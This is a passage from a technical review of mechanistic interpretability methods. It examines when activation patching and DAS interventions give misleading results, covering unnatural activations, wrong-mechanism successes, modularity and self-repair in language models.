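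Only one of the two altered activations works through this hidden pathway, although Grant and colleagues write as though both do. The other, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), is also unnatural, but it makes the units respond exactly as they do to the first natural A, so the departure disappears at the next step. A single method with a single difference vector can therefore use the natural mechanism on one input and an unnatural one on another, which an average success rate does not show.

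As one safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. In this network, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both altered activations. All three units output 0 there, and the class goes back to B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the hidden pathway was responsible, but the class also goes back to B for the second altered activation, which didn't use that pathway. This network doesn't classify the halfway point between two natural A's as A. A blend of natural states can be unnatural too, so this safeguard can reject a good result along with a bad one. Checking which units become active, their other suggestion, would distinguish the two cases.

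### Changes that the test doesn't reveal

An intervention may also have effects that appear only in situations the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the same network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. With natural activations, the network outputs C only when the context number is above 1.25. After the patch that activates unit 3, it outputs C when the number is above 0.75. If the researcher tests only contexts below 0.75, the patch seems to do nothing except turn B into A. But when the context number is 1, the patched network outputs C, which no natural activation would produce in that context.

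Researchers can't feasibly test every possible context, so they can't rule out dormant changes, which affect behavior only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues recommend testing the intervention in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space. For a model that writes out its reasoning, the context includes all the text it has yet to write. A patch might leave the next line unchanged but alter what the model does ten lines later, when it checks its work.

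### Why the harm depends on the claim

An intervention might change the inputs of a layer that adds two numbers from 3 and 4 to 5 and 2, a pair that never arises naturally. The layer still outputs 7, so the change doesn't affect the claim that its output depends on the sum. But the same intervention gives the wrong figure for how much the first number contributes, because it contributes 3 in the natural run and 5 in the altered one.

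The same applies to the hidden pathway. Adding the difference vector does make the network output A, so the third unit doesn't matter if that is the only claim. But it would be false to claim that the network classifies natural inputs as A because they activate the third unit.

Grant and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide which claims matter before they can list every harmless divergence. Sometimes researchers want to move an activation outside its natural range. For instance, the obvious way to test whether later layers ignore a direction is to change the activation along it and see whether anything downstream changes.

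There is a procedure for the narrower case in which "harmless" means having no effect on the output. The researcher finds the natural activations closest to the patched one, works out the directions in which they vary, and isolates the part of the patched activation that those directions can't account for. The researcher then adds this leftover part to many natural activations. If the output barely changes for any of them, the leftover part counts as harmless. The procedure is approximate, and it can miss dormant changes because it tests only the activations that the researcher has collected.

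### Natural vectors in an unnatural run

A full patch of written reasoning copies a vector that the model computed in the source run, so the vector on its own looks natural by the measures above. But its combination with the vectors at other positions and layers in the new run may never arise naturally.

In the triangle example, the model naturally reaches two combinations, legs of 5 and 12 with a hypotenuse of 13, and legs of 8 and 15 with a hypotenuse of 17. A patch creates a mismatched combination, such as legs of 5 and 12 with a hypotenuse of 17. The argument about rectangles applies here, with the question on one axis and the step on the other. Swaps are guaranteed to produce natural combinations only if every step can occur with every question, which isn't true when the steps depend on the question, as they should in good reasoning. Patches are therefore most likely to create unnatural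 combinations in the models whose reasoning is worth testing.

A researcher could avoid the mismatch by copying the vectors at every position. But the layers above the patch would then produce the source run's next token, so the researcher would learn nothing about which position mattered. To isolate one step, the researcher has to leave the rest of the target run in place, including the parts that conflict with the new step.

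Grant and colleagues give an example of how such a disagreement can mislead, although they consider it unlikely in real models. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

In natural activations, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only the other two numbers affect y. The target (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. If the researcher copies only h₂ from the source, the activation becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y is −1, the same as the source's result. In natural runs h₁ always cancels h₂, but the patch makes it look as if h₂ carried the information. The value 3 occurs naturally in h₂, but never when h₁ is 1.

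Exact cancellation may be rare, but a language model could easily contain components that compare two copies of the same information. After the triangle patch, the lower layers at the hypotenuse's position still reflect the written 13, while the upper layers hold 17. A component that responds to such mismatches would be active in the patched run but inactive in most ordinary runs.

This would matter for claim 3 if the component helped produce the predicted answer. Models sometimes write a wrong number and continue with the right one, as when a model wrote 16 for the hypotenuse and then added 13. During such a slip, the upper layers may hold a different number from the one in the text, much as they do after a patch. The patched model might therefore treat the written 13 as a slip, continue with 17 and answer 34. In the ordinary run, where the text and the upper layers agreed, it might have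 recalled 30 while reading the question. The patch would show that the content of the step can determine the answer, but a researcher would be wrong to infer that it did so in the ordinary run. It is an open question whether real models do this, and an answer of 34 would not show whether they do.

Researchers can reduce the mismatch by patching steps where the question allows more than one answer. Suppose a model has to pick a fruit and then name its colour, and it writes "banana" in one run and "cherry" in another. Copying the activations for "cherry" over those for "banana" doesn't contradict the earlier text. The layers below the patch still reflect "banana", which conflicts with the patched activations. Patching at a lower layer reduces this conflict, but at the lowest layers the patch is little more than an edit of the text.

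When a task lets the model choose freely, the question doesn't determine the answer, so the model has to rely on its choice. Strong dependence on that step would be unsurprising, and it wouldn't show that the model also relies on a hypotenuse it could have worked out from the legs.

### Training interventions to stay near natural states

Grant and colleagues propose to fix this by changing how DAS searches for a subspace. Ordinarily, the search rewards a rotation only for producing the predicted output. They add a second goal, the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they look for natural activations that have the values the swap is supposed to produce, such as a particular pair of operands. The loss then rewards rotations that bring the patched activation close to the average of these natural activations, in both distance and direction. A weight controls how much this goal counts relative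 to producing the predicted output.

They first tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model they had used in their measurements. The original data rarely included a natural activation with the right values, so they generated inputs that would produce one. At low weights, the patched activations came closer to natural ones and the accuracy of the predictions didn't fall. So at least part of the divergence in this experiment wasn't needed for the intervention to work.

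Their other experiments used artificial activations of 18 numbers, of which two determined the class and 16 were noise. They applied the new goal only to the subspaces that DAS had found, and left out the reward for correct outputs. The earth mover's distance along the two relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99 percent in both cases.

To test the subspaces on new data, Grant and colleagues divided the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, learned the subspace on one group and tested it on the other. Subspaces learned with the new goal transferred better than those learned from outputs alone. Over 30 training runs, each increase of 0.1 in the distance went with a drop in accuracy of about 3.4 percentage points, and the distance accounted for 73 percent of the variation. Unnatural states therefore seem to make the subspaces less accurate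 on new data, at least in these small artificial tasks.

Staying close to natural states makes hidden pathways less likely, but as Grant and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule them out. The method reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and they have no general way to tell which divergence matters for a given claim. The method also depends on the researcher's hypothesis, because someone has to decide which natural activations have "the same values" before averaging them. If the model doesn't keep the two operands as separate quantities, the average may not correspond to any state it uses. The small network with three units showed that even an average of correctly labelled states can behave unlike any of them.

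For written reasoning, it can also be hard to find a natural state to use as a target. A model that works correctly never writes a hypotenuse of 17 for legs of 5 and 12. The researcher could collect runs in which the model made this mistake and patch in their activations, which would keep the patched state closer to the natural range. But a model that has just made a mistake may also be less certain or about to check its work, and the patch would carry over these differences, which P1 is meant to exclude. A patch that changed only the hypotenuse would satisfy P1 but produce a state outside the natural range.

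## Right answers produced by the wrong mechanism

Grant and colleagues' three-unit network treated an altered B as an A because of a unit that outputs 0 on every natural input. This was a wrong-mechanism success: the intervention gave the predicted answer through a pathway the network doesn't use in natural runs. Every such case makes P2 false even though the experiment seems to have worked. But the network's weights were hand-picked, so it doesn't show that language models have such pathways. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how often wrong-mechanism successes happen and how to recognise them.

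### How a patch can bypass the carrier

The argument began with patches that swap a single direction. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, point out that such a patch needs two things. The source and target activations must differ along the direction, and changing the activation along it must affect the output. A direction that the model uses to carry a variable has both properties, but a direction can also get them from two unrelated places:

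- A disconnected direction differs between the two runs, but later layers ignore it.
- A dormant direction barely varies on natural inputs, but would affect the output if something moved it.

Patching along the diagonal between these two directions uses the difference in the disconnected one to move the dormant one.

A version of their toy network shows the arithmetic. The network copies its input x to its output by way of one number, the carrier. It also has a separate component that holds two numbers. The first always equals x, but nothing later uses it. The second is always 0 on natural inputs, but has a weight of 2:

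output = carrier + 2 × (second number)

The target input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the component holds (1, 0) in the target run and (5, 0) in the source run. The diagonal direction is v = (1/√2, 1/√2).

1. Project both activations onto v. This gives 5/√2 for the source and 1/√2 for the target.
2. Subtract, which gives 4/√2, and multiply by v, which gives (2, 2).
3. Add this to the target activation, which gives (3, 2).
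4. Compute the output, which is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

The output is exactly what the source run gives, although the carrier still holds 1.

| Copied from the source run | Component | Carrier | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Both numbers | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal direction only | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 |

Copying one direction within the component has the full effect, even though copying the whole component doesn't change the output. A full patch also copies the other diagonal, (1/√2, −1/√2), which would lower the output by 4 on its own, so the two effects cancel.

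Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a flower to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups and seems to play little part. Makelov and colleagues used DAS, the trained search for a subspace, to find a direction for the repeated name's position, once in that MLP and once in the residual stream, and then patched in the opposite position. If the gap between the two names' logits falls by 100 percent, the logits are equal.

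| Patch | Fall in the logit gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

As with the diagonal, patching the MLP direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, and most of that effect disappeared without the component that the next matrix maps to zero. Makelov and colleagues repeated the search on an MLP with random weights and found a direction with an even larger effect, so the effect doesn't require anything that the real MLP had learned.

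They expect this to be common. Two components often communicate through the residual stream past an MLP that has no role in the task. The MLP's hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so many of its directions have no effect on the MLP's output. But the MLP can write in almost any direction of the residual stream, including the one the two components use.

### The reply

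Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusions, challenging the argument at four points. (Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both papers.)

Wu and colleagues begin with the test that removes the null-space part of a direction. If the test were sound, a direction that really carries the variable would pass it, and in the toy network that direction is the carrier itself. They split the carrier into a null-space part and a remainder, patch along the remainder, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The carrier therefore fails the test, even though it is the one direction that everybody considers genuine.

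The output of 1.8 depends on how the remainder is scaled. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and the remainder is shorter. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, the output is 5 and the carrier passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network rescaling removes the problem. Their objection still holds, because the diagonal also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6, which is better than the carrier's result. In both cases, the test fails to single out the suspicious direction.

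Next, they deny that overlap with a null space is suspicious at all. Earlier layers determine how activations vary, and nothing forces this variation to avoid the directions that later layers ignore. They also redescribe the toy network. If we rotate the component by 45 degrees, its two numbers contribute x and −x to the output, and the network computes

x − x + x

Under this description, the diagonal is one of two places that hold a positive copy of x, and patching it gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Mathematically, neither description of the toy network is more correct than the other.

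Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right, and they regard a search as failed if the direction it finds flips only 4.2 percent of answers. They add that the logit gap can exaggerate a patch's effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves although the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues argue that several heads share the signal, so a single component can't be expected to flip many answers.

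Makelov and colleagues also trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair, so the search could succeed by learning to return the source's answer, which would not show how the model stores facts. This objection is convincing, and Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

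The two sides still disagree about whether to call the diagonal an illusion or a discovery about latent structure. P2 concerns the mechanism of natural runs, so it doesn't depend on the label. Under both descriptions of the toy network, copying the whole component leaves the output at 1, so the component makes no net difference between the two natural runs. This is a reason to deny that the diagonal carries the variable, if the researcher has grounds for treating the component as a unit. There are some grounds in GPT-2, because the MLP is a separate part of the architecture and the attention heads around it perform the computation. If the share in the null space can't identify wrong-mechanism successes, researchers need another way to find them.

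### Reading one feature and writing another

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that neither a null space nor a dormant direction is necessary. They combine two unrelated directions, both active in natural runs, into what they call a parasite feature. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and the other steers the output.

They demonstrated this with a rule that English doesn't have, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A competent model has no reason to implement this rule, but they trained an intervention in Pythia-1b under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb's number.

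Ordinary DAS reads and writes along the same direction. Sutter and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible map, which can read mainly along one direction and write mainly along another. Plain rotations worked much less well in their experiments. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* had already shown in 2025 that a search with arbitrary non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm.

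Their other example is closer to written reasoning. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a separate marker that it needs to carry a 1. If so, copying the marker from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a marker with rotations. The more flexible map appeared to reveal one, but the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answers. Removing both directions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Later layers may have compensated, but this is still good evidence that the model doesn't rely on the supposed marker.

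Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because patches there are less prone to illusions. Sutter and colleagues' results weaken this recommendation, since they found both of their parasite features in the residual stream. And because the steering direction is active on other inputs, the patched activation may even fall within the range that the model produces naturally.

### Planting pathways to know the answer

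In an ordinary model, researchers have no known mechanism against which to check a successful patch. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways of their own to real models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

The two main tasks each had two possible answers. In the agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and with some confidence.

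Each planted unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers entering a later MLP and outputs the amount by which this sum exceeds a threshold. The threshold lies slightly above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces. If that value is 4.0, the threshold might be 4.3, and the unit outputs 0 on every benchmark prompt. An intervention that pushes the sum to 5.3 makes it output 1, which then shifts the answer. They planted 24 units at a time, in four forms:

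- Silent pathways are new units that do nothing on natural prompts.
- Hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron beyond its usual range.
- Distributed pathways spread the same push over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

Labelling a success then takes two runs, one with the pathways on and one with them off. If a patch turns "is" into "are" with the pathways on, but the answer goes back to "is" with them off, the patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen tested 928 configurations, varying the model, task, pathway and where they intervened. They made 1,405,500 interventions in total, including full patches, difference vectors of various strengths, and directions learned with DAS.

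### Can anything tell the successes apart?

Liu and Chen compared several ways of scoring how suspicious an intervention is. For each, they report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a random genuine one. For example, if three wrong-mechanism successes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two genuine ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and anything lower means that genuine successes tend to score higher.

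The obvious way to separate genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones is to score each by the distance from its patched activation to the nearest natural one. On the gender task, this score reached only 0.21 to 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often takes a larger change. Distance did better when they included failed interventions, but a researcher interpreting a success needs to know which kind of success it is.

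Their own score, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the patch. It first records the range of each later MLP neuron over natural runs that end in the same answer. The researcher then repeats the patched run while forcing every such neuron to stay within its range, and measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears:

HPC = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

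The margin is the logit gap in favour of the answer that the patch produced, and a negative HPC counts as 0. If "are" leads "is" by 3 in the patched run and trails it by 1 in the clamped run, and a typical natural margin is 4, then HPC is (3 − (−1)) / 4 = 1. A change that has no effect on later layers scores 0, however far it moves the activation from its natural range.

The table gives the range of AUROCs across both tasks and all four models. The second row is for the procedure from Grant and colleagues that adds the unexplained part of a patched activation to natural activations.

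| Score | Single neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC with clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with projection onto nearby natural states, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The scores in the middle column are high partly because clamping switches off the planted units in silent pathways, which is almost how Liu and Chen defined the label. They therefore treat silent pathways as a sanity check and in-range pathways as the real test. On in-range pathways, clamping alone scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85, except for Qwen2.5-7B on the gender task, where no score was reliably better than chance.

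These numbers can also change substantially between runs. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the AUROC of clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many configurations are therefore more reliable than the result from any single one.

### What a trained search does with a shortcut

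When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways of the first three kinds, those pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the gender task, depending on the model and the pathway. DAS training does not favour the model's own mechanism over an easier route.

On the agreement task, the share was at most about 7 percent in GPT-2 but between 47 and 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute the low GPT-2 figure to a strong natural signal for agreement.

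They also ran a restricted version of DAS that couldn't use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. On the gender task, it still produced the predicted answer in roughly 8 to 26 percent of cases, mostly through planted pathways. A researcher who saw only the success rate might conclude that the model stores gender in a second place.

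In GPT-2, Liu and Chen largely prevented this by penalising directions that push later activations away from natural ones. On the gender task, the penalty lowered the success rate of ordinary DAS from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent, but it also cut the share of successes dominated by the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent. It didn't fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from these pathways.

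### How common the problem is

The planted pathways show what happens if a model has a convenient shortcut, but not whether ordinary models have one. To investigate this, Liu and Chen applied HPC to unmodified models and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1. A score above 1 means that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For standard methods, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions scored above 1 in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. No full patch scored above 1 in any model.

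The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. When the search excluded only the ordinary DAS direction and the one or four directions of greatest variation, about 30 percent of its successes on agreement scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). All of them came from patches at the last token. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because without a planted pathway they can't check which mechanism produced the answer. A similar search in Pythia-6.9B succeeded far more often, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. In that model, the information about gender and number probably extends beyond the few directions the search excluded.

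The low figures are reassuring only about pathways that push single neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 percent of the wrong-mechanism successes that used out-of-range pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those that used in-range ones. Suppose 250 of 1,000 successes in an ordinary model relied on unnatural combinations of neurons that were each in range. Even at 2.6 percent, the check would flag only six or seven of them, and the reported rate would be below 1 percent. The evidence therefore doesn't show how common wrong-mechanism successes are.

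HPC also misses pathways that run through attention or positions other than the last. The tasks use short prompts with a choice between two words, so the results may not carry over to a model that writes several steps before answering.

### Checks for a patching study of reasoning

Many patching studies of reasoning copy whole activations, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did with "Sorn" and "Belk". This avoids the diagonal trick because it doesn't involve searching for a direction that happens to work. The full patches in Liu and Chen's unmodified models are mildly encouraging too. Some of these patches replaced the activation at the noun while the layers below still reflected the old noun, the same kind of mismatch as in the Sorn experiment.

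An exact prediction such as "Plic" also makes a crude hidden pathway unlikely, but the patch may still trigger a mechanism that corrects slips in the model's own text. Clamping could test for this if the researcher uses comparison runs in which the model wrote "Sorn" and then answered "Plic" without any correction. If the comparison set includes runs with slips, the correcting neurons will count as natural and the test will miss them.

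For studies that learn a subspace, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend also patching the whole activation at the same place for comparison. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction, as the second diagonal does in the toy network. At one word in a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction trained with the usual DAS objective had 8.5 times the effect of patching the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of maximising the change.

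This comparison requires a source and target that differ only in the variable of interest. If a researcher wants to replace just the 23 in 23 + 41 with 52, a full patch from 52 + 17 may carry over the 17 as well. The model would then fail to output 93 even if the learned subspace is genuine.

The subspace should also work on problems that weren't used in the search, and it should work better than a random subspace of the same size. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports only the margin by which its learned subspaces beat such controls. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows why these tests matter for written arithmetic. The researchers trained a DAS intervention to swap the carried digit in four-digit problems, using about half of the residual stream's dimensions. On new problems, the swap produced the exact predicted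 answer only 1.6 percent of the time in one version of the model and 12.5 percent in the other. Success on new problems still wouldn't rule out a parasite feature, since Sutter and colleagues' interventions also worked on held-out examples. It therefore makes sense to also remove the subspace and see whether the model's ordinary reasoning gets worse.

HPC would need changes to test a chain of reasoning. It clamps neurons at the last position of a prompt, but the effect of patching a written step can reach the answer through every token the model writes afterwards. The researcher would have to clamp the neurons at each of those tokens, using ranges from natural runs at the same point in the derivation.

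## Modularity: whether the rest of the model works as before

P3 is the claim that the rest of the system kept working as before when the researcher changed one part of it. Suppose a researcher asks a model how many apples Ana and Ben have together if Ana has 4 and Ben has twice as many. The model writes "Ben has 8 apples" and answers 12. The researcher then overwrites the activations at the 8 with those for a 10, and the model still answers 12. The model may never have used the step. Or it may have used the step in the ordinary run, but worked out Ben's share again from the question after the patch. In the second case P3 is false, and the unchanged answer is poor evidence of whether the model used the step in the ordinary run.

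### Mechanisms that can change one at a time

In Pearl's theory, each equation in a causal model stands for a separate mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he takes these mechanisms to be autonomous, which means roughly that it is possible to disrupt one without disrupting the others. This is modularity, and it makes the equations more than a summary of the data. If x is the number of Ana's apples, here are two accounts of how the model gets its answer:

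- step = 2x, and answer = x + step
- step = 2x, and answer = 3x

Both accounts fit every ordinary run, because x + 2x = 3x, but they predict different answers when a researcher intervenes. If x is 4 and the researcher sets the step to 10, the first account predicts 14 and the second predicts 12. We get these predictions by replacing the equation for the step with "step = 10" and keeping the equation for the answer. If setting the step also changed how the model computes the answer, we couldn't learn from the experiment which account was true of the ordinary run.

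Woodward's four conditions for an intervention don't rule this out. They forbid a patch from affecting the answer by a route that bypasses the step. But a component that responds to the patched step by recalculating Ben's share lies on a path from the step to the answer, so the conditions allow it to change. A patch can therefore satisfy P1 completely and still fail P3.

Daniel Hausman and Woodward regard modularity as closely tied to causation itself. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they defend a principle used in many statistical methods for finding causes. It holds that once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing else except its effects gives us further information about it. They argue that anyone who gives up this principle must also give up the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects.

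### Cartwright's toaster

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks that many causal systems aren't modular. One example in *Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) is a toaster in which moving a lever breaks the electrical circuit and also moves the rack that holds the toast. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move it separately while the toaster works as designed, but the lever still causes the rack to move. Cartwright also imagines a bomb that nobody can defuse, and a separate device that works only in a vacuum under a sealed cover. Nobody can get through the cover to affect one of the device's causes without affecting all of them. If causation required modularity, either such devices would be impossible or whatever happens under the cover wouldn't be causation.

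Hausman's defence, according to Cartwright, is that the lever is only part of the cause. The rack's movement also depends on the bolts, but the break in the circuit doesn't, so each effect has some cause of its own. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes this device the toaster it is, not causes operating inside it. She adds that disturbing factors often destroy the relation between cause and effect, whereas modularity would require them to change the effect and leave the relation intact.

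Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in their original argument and restated it, but were not persuaded by some of Cartwright's criticisms. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, objected that their proof was invalid and that its premise concerned a particular test for causation, not the claim that causes can be used to manipulate effects.

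P3 requires only the system in the experiment to be modular, not every causal system, so Cartwright's advice to check each case applies whoever is right about causation in general. She also points out that when a system isn't modular and a manipulation affects the outcome by a second route, the researcher can subtract that effect if they know its size, although it's most convenient if the effect is zero. In a language model, a researcher can therefore tolerate a component that compensates for a patch if they can find it and measure its effect.

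### What a patch leaves unchanged

A patched network is modular by construction at the level of single units, because a patch leaves the weights the same and every other unit still computes the same function of its inputs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect* that a network's computation already has the form of a causal model. The toaster's problem doesn't arise, because software can overwrite any activation separately.

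What can fail is modularity in the simpler causal model that the researcher draws. Nobody describes a model's reasoning with an equation for every unit. A researcher is more likely to propose something like "step 2 leads to step 3, which leads to the answer", where each arrow summarises a vast number of computations as they behave in ordinary runs. (What makes such a summary correct is a question about the level of description.) For the apples, a third account of the model is possible:

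- step = 2x, and answer = x + step if the step equals 2x, but 3x otherwise

In every ordinary run, this model adds the written step to Ana's apples. If a patch changes the step to 10, the model answers 12. The equation "answer = x + step" then no longer holds, although no weight has changed.

The arrows in such a diagram also don't correspond to separate parts of the model. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, so the attention heads that help write step 2 may also help write step 3 and the answer. If a researcher switches off one of these heads throughout the run, all three can change. Patching the head's output at one position is closer to changing a single arrow.

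### Self-repair in a model with two components

In self-repair, later components make up for a component that a researcher has removed. Suppose component A adds a = 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a later component B adds max(0, 2 − a). B is a backup that contributes only when a falls below 2.

| Intervention | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
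| Remove B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove A and hold B at its ordinary value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the logit by only 1. This is A's total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later components. A's direct effect, the change in the output when every other component keeps its ordinary value, is 3. The difference of 2 is the amount of self-repair. Someone who removed the components one at a time would conclude that A matters a little and B doesn't matter, although together they account for the whole logit.

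A written step has no direct effect on the answer in this sense. As McGrath and colleagues note, only attention connects one position to another, so if every attention head keeps its ordinary output, changing an earlier step can't affect the answer. To measure a comparable effect for a step, the researcher has to choose which components to hold fixed and which to let respond.

Whether self-repair violates modularity depends on the model the researcher has written down. If that model includes the equation B = max(0, 2 − A), removing A changes B's value but breaks no equation. The only mistake would be to treat the drop of 1 as A's whole contribution. But if A never fell below 2 in ordinary runs, B was always 0, and a researcher who had only those runs would have had no reason to include it. They would have written "total = A", which fails when they remove A, because the total is 2 instead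 of 0. P3 is about the researcher's model, so self-repair makes it false in this case. Adding B to the model solves the problem, but the researcher has to discover B first.

### How much language models repair

Early in mechanistic interpretability research, Wang and colleagues found self-repair in the form of backup heads in GPT-2 Small. They suspected it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then added more to the logit of the model's preferred token, and some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for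 about 70 percent of the drop in the logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text from their training data. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

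Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a factor that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the rest is divided by a smaller factor and contributes more to the logits. Suppose a logit of 15 includes 0.5 from the head, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2 percent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, and the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. Rescaling can hide the effect of a reasoning step even if no component has recovered the step's content.

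*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, offers a way to look for real backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measurements of single components in the undisturbed model can't always tell a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore remove a known set of components S, such as A in the example above, and score every other component u by

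growth(u) = effect of removing u when S is gone − effect of removing u when S is present

B would score 2 − 0 = 2. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores 0, however important it is. (Their actual measure of an effect covers the logits of the whole vocabulary and gives likely tokens more weight.)

They tested this on GPT-2 Small with the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used. Much of the model's performance on this task comes from three "name mover" heads, for which earlier research had identified eight backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the three heads, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Conditional co-ablation ranked the backups above the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model reached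 0.665, and a similar score that measured effects only after the removal reached 0.758.

Any large disturbance might have had this result, so they also tested other sets of three heads. From 5,000 random sets, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the shift in output. Removing these sets gave an AUROC of only about 0.40, so the backups responded to the loss of the name movers in particular. Fixing the normalisation factors at their ordinary values raised the main result to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain it either.

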